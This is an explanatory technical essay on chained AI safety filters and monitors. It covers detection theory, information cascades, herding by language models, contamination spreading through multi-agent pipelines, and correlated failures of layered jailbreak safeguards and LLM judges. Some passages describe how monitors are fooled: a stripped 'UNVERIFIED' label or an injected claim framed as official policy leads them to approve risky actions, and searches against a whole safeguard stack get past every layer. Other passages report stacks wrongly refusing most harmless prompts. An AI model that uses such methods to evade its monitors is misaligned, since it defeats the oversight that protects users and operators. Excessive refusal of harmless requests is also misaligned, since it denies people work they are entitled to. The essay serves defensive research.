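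The data processing inequality limits only what a stage can derive from the message it receives. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), which applies the inequality to multi-step reasoning, shows that evidence taken directly from the source can increase the available information again. A handoff filter that can open the original email, or look up the supplier's bank details in the company's records, is therefore not limited to the information in the summary.

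The theorem also applies only to ideal detectors. A real filter may miss one planted sentence in a 30-page attachment but catch it in a five-line summary, because the summary makes the evidence easier to use. *PACE* (2026), a study of when multi-agent systems help, similarly notes that the argument for using one model rather than several assumes that the single model's reasoning does not degrade over longer contexts.

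### Longer chains

If each stage makes a fresh observation, a longer chain could in principle become more accurate. Engineers call this arrangement a tandem network. Each detector receives a short message from the one before it, makes its own observation, and sends a message to the next. The last detector decides between two hypotheses, such as "harmful" and "harmless". The observations are independent given the true hypothesis. For someone who could see all of them, the probability of error would approach zero as the chain grew.

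With one-bit messages, whether the chain can match this depends on how convincing a single observation can be. Likelihood ratios are bounded if there is a limit, as in the running example, where every signal multiplies the odds by a factor between 0.105 and 18. They are unbounded if observations can be arbitrarily convincing, even if such observations are rare.

When likelihood ratios are bounded, the error never approaches zero. *On Learning with Finite Memory* (Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis, 2012) proves this for every set of decision rules. For the error to vanish, the running decision must keep switching occasionally, or some chains would get stuck on the wrong answer. Switches away from the right answer must also die out. But with bounded ratios, any observation that triggers a switch when the item is harmful also occurs, with comparable probability, when it is harmless. Rules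 that let the chain escape from wrong answers therefore make it abandon right ones too often. The result also covers pipelines in which a block is final, since these are the special case where every later detector copies a block.

With unbounded likelihood ratios, the error can approach zero as the chain grows. *Bayesian Design of Tandem Networks for Distributed Detection With Multi-bit Sensor Decisions* (Tarighati and Jaldén, 2014) reports that a chain's error always falls more slowly than exponentially, while the error falls exponentially when all the detectors report directly to one decision-maker. The paper gives formulas for a standard case in which each detector measures a value of +1 or −1 with Gaussian noise of variance 1. A single detector is wrong 16% of the time. By those formulas, a chain of ten detectors passing one-bit messages is wrong about 2% of the time, and a decision-maker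 who sees all ten measurements is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

Relying on unbounded likelihood ratios is unwise. In *Robust Decentralized Detection and Social Learning in Tandem Networks*, Ho, Tay and colleagues (2015) suppose that each observation has some small probability of coming from an unknown distribution instead of the expected one. An extreme observation might then come from the unknown distribution, which limits how strong the evidence from it can be. If this contamination can occur under both hypotheses, with a probability that doesn't shrink along the chain, the worst-case error no longer goes to zero. Filters that read text from strangers surely meet inputs unlike their test data, so the bounded case is the safer model for them.

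### Each filter's own error, or the final one

A detector can aim to make its own output as accurate as possible, or to make the last detector's output accurate. Ho and colleagues call the first aim social learning and the second decentralised detection. A detector that minimises its own error copies its predecessor unless its own evidence is strong. With the running example's costs put in, and with $m$ and $f$ now standing for the predecessor's miss and false-alarm rates, it overrules a pass if its likelihood ratio is above

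$$\frac{1-p}{20\,p}\cdot\frac{1-f}{m}$$

and overrules a block, where it can, if its likelihood ratio is below

$$\frac{1-p}{20\,p}\cdot\frac{f}{1-m}.$$

For the handoff filter, these thresholds are 47 and 0.275. An alarm (18) is below 47, so it is too weak to overrule a pass, but a quiet signal (0.105) is below 0.275, so it is strong enough to overrule a block. As the predecessor gets more accurate, the thresholds move apart and the detector copies the predecessor's decision more often.

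The two aims can lead to different designs. Suppose the input filter can tell strong alarms from weak ones. Strong alarms occur on 60% of harmful emails and 1% of harmless ones, and weak alarms occur on 30% of harmful emails and 4% of harmless ones, so the overall alarm rates are still 90% and 5%. An email has a 38% chance of being harmful if it triggers a strong alarm and a 7% chance if it triggers a weak one. Both are above the 4.8% threshold for blocking, so an input filter that minimises its own cost blocks both, the handoff filter ignores its alarms, and the pipeline's cost is 695.

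A designer who cares about the final decision would have the input filter block only emails that set off a strong alarm. Judged alone, this filter is worse, with a cost of 899. But it lets through enough harmful emails that one flagged by the handoff filter now has a 6.8% chance of being harmful, which is high enough to act on. The pipeline's cost falls to 669 as a result. A company that gives each team a target for its own filter's accuracy would reject this design.

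The gap can also be zero, as in Tarighati and Jaldén's bell-curve case, which is symmetric between the two hypotheses. There, the one-bit rules that are best for the final decision also minimise each detector's own error. In long chains, however, Ho and colleagues show that designing for the final error can drive it to zero even if observations can be arbitrarily convincing in only one direction, such as towards "harmful". Detectors that minimise their own errors need observations that can be arbitrarily convincing in both directions to achieve this.

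Giving every detector a stake in later decisions doesn't necessarily close the gap. Drakopoulos and colleagues study a game in which each detector sees the last $K$ decisions and values correct decisions by itself and its successors, with less weight on more distant ones. The signals' likelihood ratios are bounded. If $K$ is at least two, a central designer can write rules that drive the probability of error to zero. Under these rules, most detectors copy, but occasionally one starts a search, which changes the running decision only if a series of later signals supports the change. Yet the error probability doesn't vanish in any equilibrium of the game, including perfect Bayesian equilibria. If it did, a detector far down the chain would be nearly certain that its predecessors were right, and starting a search would probably make it err. It would copy instead, and so would everyone after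 it, which would end the learning that made the predecessors reliable. The designer's rules are also impractical, because the error probability falls extremely slowly.

### Herding

Economists call this copying "herding". Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, define an information cascade as a situation in which an agent's best action doesn't depend on its private signal. In their basic example, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability $p$, and sees what earlier people did but not their signals.

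Ann follows her signal, so Bob can work out what it was. If his agrees, he does the same, and if it disagrees, he tosses a coin. Suppose both adopt. Carol knows that Ann had a good signal and that Bob probably did too, so she adopts even if her own signal is bad. Her choice then tells the next person nothing, and everyone after her is in Carol's position. The probability that a cascade settles on the right action is

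$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}.$$

For $p = 0.7$ this is 75%, only slightly better than one person deciding alone. If people could see one another's signals, accuracy would approach 100%.

In the running example, the cascade begins at the second filter, the handoff filter. It passes everything, so an item's arrival at a third filter gives no evidence beyond the input filter's decision. The third filter and every later one should therefore ignore their alarms too. Ten filters that each minimise their own cost miss 10% of harmful items, the same as one filter, at a cost of 695. If a single decision-maker saw all ten signals and blocked on five or more alarms, the cost would be about 1, provided the errors were independent. Once an item has passed the first filter, two later alarms together would raise the probability that it is harmful from 0.1% to 26%, but no filter in the chain sees both.

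A better first stage can make herding worse. If Ann's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Bob always defers to her, and so does everyone after him. The group's accuracy is then 71%, down from 75% when Ann's signal is also right 70% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy of having the most senior judges vote last. The Talmud describes this practice for the ancient Hebrew high court, and US Navy courts still use it. Putting the most accurate filter last follows the same logic, but it only delays a cascade unless the later filters are better than all the earlier ones combined.

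Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. A public signal can break a cascade even if it is no more informative than one person's private signal. In a pipeline, auditing a few emails could break a cascade if the audit showed that the input filter was missing more than its owners thought.

This copying is rational given what each stage can see, but language models also copy when they shouldn't. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found that 13 models choosing songs mostly followed earlier choices more than people did. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models in a sequence almost never corrected the first model's errors.

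### What a richer message repairs

A pass-or-block decision discards information about the filter's confidence. In the example with strong and weak alarms, the input filter could instead block inputs that raise a strong alarm, pass those that raise a weak alarm with a warning label attached, and pass the rest unlabeled. The handoff filter would then act on its own alarm only when the label was present.

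| Design | Cost per 10,000 emails |
|---|---|
| Pass or block, each filter minimises its own cost | 695 |
| Pass or block, designed for the final decision | 669 |
| Input filter forwards "alarm" or "quiet", handoff filter decides | 405 |
| Input filter blocks strong alarms and labels weak ones | 379 |

Forwarding the full score would also cost 379, because the label already separates all the cases that call for different decisions. Most of the gain comes from letting the second filter clear emails that the first would have blocked, and the finer score adds a little more.

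Allowing a few more message values also helps in long chains. Tarighati and Jaldén report that Cover devised four-valued messages that drive the error to zero even when likelihood ratios are bounded, and that Koplowitz later showed that three values are enough for two hypotheses. In their own simulations, four-bit messages (16 values) performed almost as well as unlimited ones in chains of up to 20 detectors with weak signals and up to 10 with stronger ones. These channels were free of errors, unlike a summary that sometimes drops the warning.

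Giving agents more options can make their choices less informative. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider agents who state a probability from a fixed menu and lose the square of their error. With signals that are right 70% of the time and a menu of 0 and 1, the first agent follows its signal and has an expected loss of 0.3. If ½ is added to the menu, the agent chooses it whatever its signal is, because this reduces the expected loss to 0.25. Its choice is then uninformative, and every later agent does the same. With five options, however, the eventual error is less than half as large as with three. A filter that can answer "block", "pass" or "unsure" may likewise answer "unsure" too often to be useful if its owner penalises confident mistakes heavily.

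It also matters who combines the messages. *The Value of Feedback in Decentralized Detection* (Tay, 2011) compares networks in which some sensors see others' messages before sending their own. If the sensors cooperate and the last one receives every message, the others can ignore one another without slowing the fall in error as sensors are added. If the later sensors and the decision-maker get only a one-bit summary of the first group's messages, the error falls more slowly. In a pipeline built on this result, each filter would attach its own reading to the item, and the last filter would combine the readings. Tay's results are for large numbers of sensors, so seeing an earlier reading may still help when there are only two or three filters.

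## Do problems get harder to detect as real models pass them along?

Experiments with real models suggest that detection gets worse along a chain. Most of the decline comes at stages that rewrite what they receive, with much less at stages that only pass it on. The data processing inequality doesn't determine how much evidence is lost when a model summarises an email.

### 346 errors in a financial pipeline

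In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a four-stage pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher model extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency. Each stage receives only the previous stage's output. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. After the researcher answered each of 140 questions, a script altered two or three numbers in the answer, 346 in total. It shifted amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points.

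Two detectors then examined every stage's output. The larger model GPT-4o acted as a judge, looking for suspicious claims without access to the correct answers. The other detector, a program, compared the numbers with the correct answers, the source extracts and the researcher's unaltered output.

| Output of | Judge | Number matcher | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
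| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

At the last stage, both detectors missed 82 of the 346 errors. The analyst and the writer cause nearly all of the decline in detection, and the reviewer makes little difference. In the paper's illustration, the analyst computes an 8.3% rise from a false cost figure, the writer blames supply chain disruptions for the rise, and the reviewer approves the reasoning.

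Singh and Pawar overstate their result when they write that every error was detectable at the first stage. At least one detector caught 97.7% of the 346 errors there, or 338, so both missed about eight. Their error-by-error breakdown supports the weaker claim that every error was caught at one or more of the four stages. It lists seven errors that the detectors missed at the first stage and caught later, though its rows add up to 344 errors instead of 346.

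The decline in detection may also overstate how much harder the errors became to detect, because the percentages are shares of all 346 errors, including any that a later stage left out. In a separate run with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, only 66% of the errors were still present after the writer stage, so some of the errors the table counts as missed may no longer have been in the text. The study also doesn't report the judge's false-alarm rate, so we can't calculate how much its likelihood ratio fell.

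Of five models that judged the researcher's output, the weakest caught 51% of the errors and the best, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 87%. Altered dollar amounts were harder to catch than altered percentages, because a large company's costs can be off by 15% and still look plausible. Singh and Pawar project that Qwen's rate would fall to 60–65% by the last stage, but they did not test this.

### Problems that spread

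A problem can also become more common along a chain. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) injected false facts, preferences or instructions into the planner, the first stage of a pipeline that continued with an executor, a specialist and a validator. All four stages again ran on GPT-4o-mini, with separate contexts. In 100 runs without a defence, a judge model found the injected content in the planner's output 40 times, the executor's 47 times, the specialist's 72 times and the validator's 75 times.

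These figures measure how often the problem was present, because the judge looked for the specific content Wang had injected. An ordinary filter would not have that information. The figures also imply that in at least 35 runs the final output showed the contamination and the planner's output did not. A preference such as "always recommend Python" may have no visible effect until a later stage has to choose a language. Contamination could also travel through a shared registry of tools, which a filter on the planner's text would not check.

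Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, gave the first agent in six popular multi-agent frameworks a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. In five, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even where one agent was assigned to review the work. In the sixth, a chain built with LangChain, 89% of agents did.

They model the spread like an infection. For a one-way chain, let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that stage $i$ has adopted the error by round $t$. Then

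$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\,\beta\, s_{i-1}(t),$$

where $\beta$ is the chance that a stage picks up an error from its predecessor and $\delta$ is the chance that it drops one it already has. In a five-stage chain that passed along a meaningless codeword, the best fit was $\beta = 0.92$ and $\delta = 0.005$. A codeword gives a model no reason to object, but the fits to logs of actual attacks were similar in one respect. For the two chain frameworks, $\beta$ was 0.985 and 0.593, and $\delta$ was almost zero in both. The stages differed in how readily they picked up an error, but hardly ever dropped one.

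Xie and colleagues also derive a warning test, $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$, where $\rho(A)$ measures how strongly the agents' connections feed back on one another. The test doesn't help with a one-way pipeline, because nothing feeds back and $\rho(A)$ is zero. It therefore never predicts growth, even though an error can reach every stage.

Explanations deteriorate too. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, consider a company whose hiring tool relies on other companies' models. The company has to explain its decisions but can't examine those models, so it combines their explanations with its own. Each explanation estimates how much every input feature affects the output. If $E$ is the expected squared error of the explanation furthest upstream, the error after a chain of depth $d$ is at most

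$$C^{\,d-1}E + K\left(1 + C + \dots + C^{\,d-2}\right),$$

where $C$ and $K$ are constants. When $C$ is above 1, this bound grows exponentially with depth. In simulations, explanations that the researchers built up along the chain diverged further from those computed with full access as the chain got deeper. The simulated models were small neural networks, so the rates don't apply to language models. The problem would still arise in a pipeline whose filters pass on reasons for their scores, because a later filter can't check those reasons without the source.

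### Why rewriting hides problems

Models can pass a message along with little loss. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) instructed models to relay every fact in a twelve-fact briefing through six handoffs. With a strong model, at least 97% of the facts survived in every message format. With a weak 1.5-billion-parameter model, 61% to 82% survived. Zeng concludes that severe loss requires either a weak model or stages that transform the content. This fits the financial pipeline, where detection fell at the analyst and writer stages but barely changed at the reviewer stage.

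Faithful copying also preserves errors. When Zeng changed a name halfway along the weak model's chains, the wrong name reached the end of 83–100% of them, depending on the format.

Transformation makes detection harder because it removes the cues that a detector uses. A program can match a cost figure against a filing, but once the analyst converts the figure to a growth rate, the program has to work backwards from the rate. The invoice pipeline removes a cue in the same way when it turns a planted instruction into "supplier has new bank details".

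In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested the effect of removing one such cue. Eleven models acted as monitors, approving or refusing actions such as giving a contractor access to data. Each action came with a note that it was authorised, and in one version the note was labelled "UNVERIFIED". Without the label, approval of risky actions rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 48% to nearly 100% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the other models approved almost everything even with the label, so their approval rates had little room to rise.

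Ordinary components remove this cue even without an attacker. In Hu's audit, summarisers lost the meaning of "unverified" in 10–13% of outputs, and models that compressed notes for memory lost it in 36–90%. When Hu put a summariser and a memory compressor in front of three monitors, the monitors' approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% to 57–81%.

The missing label was only part of the cause. A better summariser kept the wording about verification 98% of the time, but the monitors still approved 43–48% of the risky actions. The chain had also changed how long and how assertive the notes were.

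Later versions of a claim often sound more certain than the original. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this to the handoff between stages, where one stage has to commit to something concrete, such as a plan or a filled-in field, and the next receives it without the doubts behind it. According to *LProp* (2026), later steps may then treat a tentative judgment as a reliable premise, and passing on a confidence score doesn't fully solve this because the score omits the alternatives. Human readers can be misled too. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers found texts more polished and credible after 100 rounds of AI rewriting, although the texts conveyed facts less well.

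Some of this loss is avoidable. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which studied chains of translations, found less distortion when sampling was less random and when prompts limited how far a model could depart from the original. In Zeng's test, a strong model told to convey every fact and keep names and numbers verbatim preserved all twelve facts, in shorter messages than a structured data format needed.

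### Accidental errors and harmful inputs

Singh and Pawar used a script to choose errors at random, so their results are evidence about accidental errors, not about senders who look for a filter's weak spots. Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim into messages. It rarely affected the final result when stated plainly, but when they made it sound like official policy, it succeeded in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks.

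Planted instructions may also last longer than factual errors. Wang injected several kinds of content into conversations with Llama-3.1-8B and tested for it ten turns later. The model rejected a false claim about the capital of France every time, but still followed injected preferences and instructions in all ten tests. It could check the factual claim, but not a preference, against what it already knew. However, two other models that Wang tested did adopt false facts.

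Hu's tests come closest to a filter for harmful inputs. Monitors approved 16% of 754 harmful prompts from a standard test set with no claim of authorisation, 23% with a claim marked as unverified, and 30% with an unmarked claim. They approved 53%, 63% and 74% of 250 unsafe uses of software tools in the same three conditions. Removing the marking made less difference here than for the most responsive monitors in the first test, probably because a plainly harmful request contains other evidence of harm. Whether a request to change bank details is harmful, however, depends on who sent it, and a summary can easily omit that.

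The general mechanism thus applies to harmful inputs too, but the detection rates from the financial pipeline don't. Rewriting can even help, because the model reading a planted instruction may leave it out, just as the writer left out some of the false numbers. None of these experiments provides the numbers the invoice game would need, because none follows planted instructions through a chain with the same filter at every stage and a measured false-alarm rate.

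### Signal quality depends on the chain

The invoice tree gives both filters' signals the same probabilities. The experiments contradict this assumption. For a filter at position $k$, the chance of an alarm is better written as

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{item},\, k,\, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}),$$

where $a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}$ are what the earlier components did.

The false-alarm rate can change along with the miss rate. Hu's Llama monitor approved 5% of risky actions and refused 57% of safe ones when the "UNVERIFIED" label was in place. The same monitor approved 81% of the risky actions and refused none of the safe ones when it was placed after the summariser and memory compressor.

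Such changes can reverse a design decision. GPT-4o caught 29% fewer errors at the end of the financial pipeline than at the start. Suppose the handoff filter also catches 29% fewer harmful items because it reads summaries, while its false-alarm rate stays at 5%. It would then flag 64% of harmful items instead of 90%. The table shows the expected cost per 10,000 items, assuming independent errors.

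| Design | Handoff filter flags 90% | Handoff filter flags 64% |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter alone | 695 | 695 |
| Handoff filter alone | 695 | 1,215 |
| Block only if both flag | 405 | 873 |

The both-flag rule is now worse than using the input filter alone, because a pass from the handoff filter is no longer strong enough evidence to clear an email that the input filter flagged. Even after that pass, the email has a 6.4% chance of being harmful, which is above the 4.8% threshold for blocking. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the handoff filter is worth having only if it flags at least 74% of harmful items.

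Representing this in the game requires a separate node for the reading model in the influence diagram, with an arrow to the handoff filter's signal. This is a chance node if the model's behaviour is fixed, and a decision node if a team tunes the model, for example to write shorter summaries. If a team does tune it, the handoff filter's best threshold depends on what that team does. In practice, the company has to test the handoff filter on the reading model's summaries and repeat the test whenever the reading model changes.

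### Where to put the check

Singh and Pawar also compared positions for a check, using the Gemini version of their pipeline.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that survive | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of inserted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but the comparison is biased toward early checks. The final check could detect errors but not correct them, so it could hardly have reduced their survival. A final check that could withhold a report would have done better. The checks at the handoffs could also compare against the correct answers, which real filters usually lack.

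The first handoff check caught 75.4% of the errors, and the other two together added only 1.5 percentage points. This too is partly due to the design, because every error entered at the first stage. In a pipeline where later stages read web pages or call tools, new problems can enter after the first check.

Wang's results support checking at every handoff. Validation at each boundary reduced contamination of the final output from 75% of runs to zero, although at least one agent still showed contamination in 60% of runs. Checking only the planner's output would have missed the runs in which contamination first appeared after the planner. The zero is a best case because Wang's validator compared outputs with clean reference versions.

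Early checks also leave less to undo. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second, fourth or sixth step of a workflow, agents had already produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of contaminated work, respectively. This figure rises almost by definition as intervention comes later, so it measures how much there is to clean up, not how hard the problem is to detect.

A check needs the power to block what it flags, wherever it sits in the pipeline. Xie and colleagues' defence screens each message and sends false claims back for correction. In its strictest setting, it kept the final result clean in 94% of runs. Without the power to block, it did so in 3%, about the same as no defence. Relying on a later stage to repair the errors it finds is also risky. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), models that rejected an earlier answer on a non-trivial problem replaced it with another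 wrong one more than half the time. In a payment pipeline, then, holding a suspect invoice is safer than letting a model guess the right account.

Checking everything takes many tokens (units of text). The strictest setting used about 57,600 per usable result. A version that fully verified uncertain claims only when they came from the most influential agents used about 30,800 and kept 93% of results clean. A high rate of clean results can be misleading, though. One rival guardrail kept 79% clean, but only 11% of its runs produced a result that was both clean and usable.

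A check works better if it doesn't share the context of the model it is checking. When Wang asked models to review their own answers in the same conversation, contamination fell for two models, stayed at 75% for GPT-4o-mini and rose from 70% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4. In another test, a separate call with a clean context reduced contamination for all eight models, by a median of 36.5%.

For the invoice pipeline, the evidence suggests putting the main filter on the email, before the reading model rewrites it. Because problems can appear late, a second check just before the payment should compare the bank details with the company's own records rather than rely on the summary. The reading model should also quote verbatim any request to change those details and mark it as unverified in a separate data field. Hu recommends such a field because merely telling monitors to distrust unverified claims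 was unreliable. Some models still approved risky actions, and others began to refuse legitimate ones.

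## How much protection does a second or third filter add?

If two filters each miss 10% of harmful items and err independently, the product rule gives the share that both miss as 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. But if each filter also wrongly flags 5% of harmless items, a pipeline that blocks whatever either filter flags will wrongly block 9.75% of them.

The product rule fails when some inputs are hard for every filter. Suppose each filter misses only 2% of harmful emails in nine cases out of ten, but 82% of the remaining tenth, perhaps because those emails read exactly like a routine change of bank details. Each filter's overall miss rate is still 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82, or 10%. But even if the filters err independently on any given email, the share that both miss is

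$$0.9\times 0.02^2 + 0.1\times 0.82^2 = 0.0676.$$

Together, the two filters miss 6.8% of harmful emails, almost seven times what the product rule predicts. The hard tenth accounts for 82% of the first filter's misses, so the second filter receives mostly hard cases and misses 68% of the harmful emails that reach it. A third filter of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate to 5.5%, while the product rule predicts 0.1%. Reaching 1% would take twelve filters. If their false alarms were independent, they would block 46% of harmless email.

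The usual measure of this overlap is the phi coefficient. If the filters' miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the share of harmful items that both miss is $P_{12}$, then

$$\varphi = \frac{P_{12}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

Phi is 0 when the product rule holds and 1 when the filters miss exactly the same items. In the email example, phi is 0.0576/0.09, or 0.64. For two filters that each miss 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% plus 9% times phi, so a phi of 0.11 raises it from 1% to about 2%.

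### Why separate development is not enough

The theory behind this example comes from aerospace software. Engineers had proposed that several teams write the same program independently, so that a majority vote could outvote any one team's bugs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when the resulting programs would fail independently. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all the programs that teams might write that fail on input $x$, and let $Q$ describe how often each input occurs. For two programs drawn at random, the chance that both fail, minus the product rule's prediction, is

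$$\int \theta(x)^2\,dQ-\left(\int \theta(x)\,dQ\right)^2.$$

This is the variance of $\theta$, which is never negative and is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. In the email example it is 0.0576, the gap between 6.76% and 1%.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two similar coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and both coins are always under the same one. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%, although neither coin affects the other.

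The product rule can overstate reliability even when failures are rare. In one of their examples, programs fail on average twice in 10,000 runs, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. The voting system needs 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, while the product rule implies that five are enough. They had to assume the distribution of difficulty, because nobody had measured one. They also show that adding programs can make a majority vote less reliable. On an input that causes 60% of programs to fail, a larger panel is more likely to contain a wrong majority.

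The theorem averages over pairs of filters drawn from one population, but a designer can draw each filter from a different population. If the difficulty of inputs is given by $\theta_A$ for one kind of filter and $\theta_B$ for the other, the same algebra gives a covariance in place of the variance, and a covariance can be negative. Suppose the second filter in the email example also misses 82% of a hard tenth, but a different tenth from the first filter. Both filters then miss only 0.36% of harmful emails, which is lower than the rate given by the product rule.

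Improving the filters can erode this advantage. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. Two teams that tune their filters on the same known attacks should expect a similar trade-off.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured the overlap for defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with harmful requests. Their stack had seven layers:

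- two filters that look for statistically unusual text
- two probes that read the protected model's internal activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer
- a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies prompts and replies
- a system prompt that primes the model to refuse
- an aggregator that runs several altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority response.

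The safeguards protected Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, two small models from 2023. For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated search evolved prompts against one safeguard at a time, and the researchers repeated the procedure three times.

With no safeguard, the attack succeeded against Vicuna 74% of the time. Five of the seven safeguards left that figure between 72% and 75%. The aggregator lowered it to 65% and the guard model to 3%.

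Among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model, phi ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, but this correlation partly reflects the model behind the safeguards. An attack counts as a success only if the prompt gets past the safeguard and the model then complies. Even two filters that do nothing will therefore seem to succeed and fail together, because the model resists the same requests each time. To control for this, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack repeatedly on the unprotected model, and pairs of those runs had an average phi of 0.620. Ten of the 15 safeguard pairs were below that average, and the highest was only 0.026 above it, while the control estimates spanned 0.094. The study therefore did not show that any pair of mechanisms fails together more than two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model.

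Most of the association comes from differences in difficulty between requests. When the researchers held difficulty constant, measured by how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average phi fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. A second method attributed 83% of the association to difficulty. On Llama-2, which is far more resistant, difficulty explained only 34%, and the control runs differed too much from one another to judge any pair.

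The small remainder is relevant to whether two mechanisms share a defect, but it doesn't mean that few attacks get through. Attacks that succeed because it is easy to get the model to comply with the request also count.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran 800 of the evolved prompts through every safeguard. Two of the filters blocked none of them, so each had a phi of 1 with the other and with no defence. A high block rate can also be misleading. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but hardly any of those would have succeeded without the probe.

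Attacking the assembled stack tests its protection directly. The prediction in the table is the share of requests on which every member failed when the researchers attacked each one separately, so it accounts for overlapping failures, which the product rule ignores.

| Stack protecting Vicuna | Best member alone | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
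| Both text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Second text filter and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The six-layer stack beat its strongest layer by about 7 percentage points, but the gain predicted from testing the layers separately was 17. A search against the whole stack can look for prompts that get past all its layers at once, which separate searches cannot reveal.

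Wrongful refusals also exceeded the prediction. Vicuna alone refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts, and with the guard model it refused 26%. The predicted rate for the full stack was 60%, the share of prompts that at least one of its seven members refused when tested alone. The stack actually refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no member had refused alone. Some layers change what the model generates, so later layers receive different text than they did in their own tests. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the full stack refused all but two. Adding the other six layers to the guard model increased protection by at most one percentage point, which is within the margin of error, and more than tripled wrongful refusals.

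Even the guard model's 3% depends on the attack. When a language model rewrote the requests instead, it got past the guard 19% of the time, using one-thirtieth as many attempts. The study covers two small models and single prompts, so its percentages are weak evidence about current commercial stacks.

### Rules and judges

Four of the seven safeguards in that stack work through the protected model. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared five layers whose mechanisms Yang judges to be more different from each other. The data were 1,119 actions by AI agents, such as shell commands, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One layer was a set of hand-written rules that match patterns in the text. The other four were language models acting as judges, three Claude models and one from OpenAI. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers.

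Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or about 10.5%. Under the product rule, about six actions would be missed by both, but they both missed 29. The rule layer missed 75. Under the product rule, it would share about eight of those misses with Haiku, and it shared nine.

Yang converts such counts into a number of "multiplication-equivalent" layers, meaning how many independent layers of the same average strength would do as well. For two layers this is

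$$n=\frac{2\ln P_{12}}{\ln p_1+\ln p_2},$$

which equals 2 when the product rule holds. For the hard-email example it is 1.17. The results below count an action as missed if the layer only escalated it to a human.

| Pair | Median phi | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 0.430 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Rules and a judge | 0.014 | 1.86 to 2.09 |

The correlation was statistically significant for all six pairs of judges but for none of the four pairs that included the rule layer. Using judges from different companies helped little. When Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, each of its pairs with the other judges amounted to between 1.26 and 1.34 layers. Larger stacks show the same pattern. The three Claude judges all missed the same 32 dangerous actions. Adding the OpenAI judge reduced that to 19, and adding the rules reduced it to 2.

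Yang compares the judges' correlations with a range of 0.30 to 0.75 from the first version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, which their November revision has replaced. The comparison is loose in any case, because one study measures successful attacks on a model and the other measures missed actions when there is no attacker.

A layer can be independent and still be weak. The rule layer missed 53% of the 87 dangerous actions that involved cloud systems and user identities. Extra rules for cloud commands reduced the layer's total misses by 20%, but the judges were already catching every action the new rules caught, so the stack as a whole caught no more than before. The new rules also raised the correlation between rules and judges, much as the work on debugging would suggest.

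The evidence that the rule layer is independent of the judges is limited. Yang tested whether its correlation with them was small enough to treat as zero, but could not establish this from the data. The gap between pairs of judges and pairs that include the rule layer is clear only when all three collections of actions are combined. On 558 risky code snippets from another research team, where every layer missed most cases, pairs that include the rule layer were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang also could not settle how much of the judges' overlap comes from the difficulty of the cases. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method.

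The miss rate also depends on whether an escalation counts as a catch. One judge often returned "review" instead of "block", and its miss rate was 1.4% if escalations count and 9.8% if they don't. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on that choice. A company should count escalations as catches only if someone reviews them.

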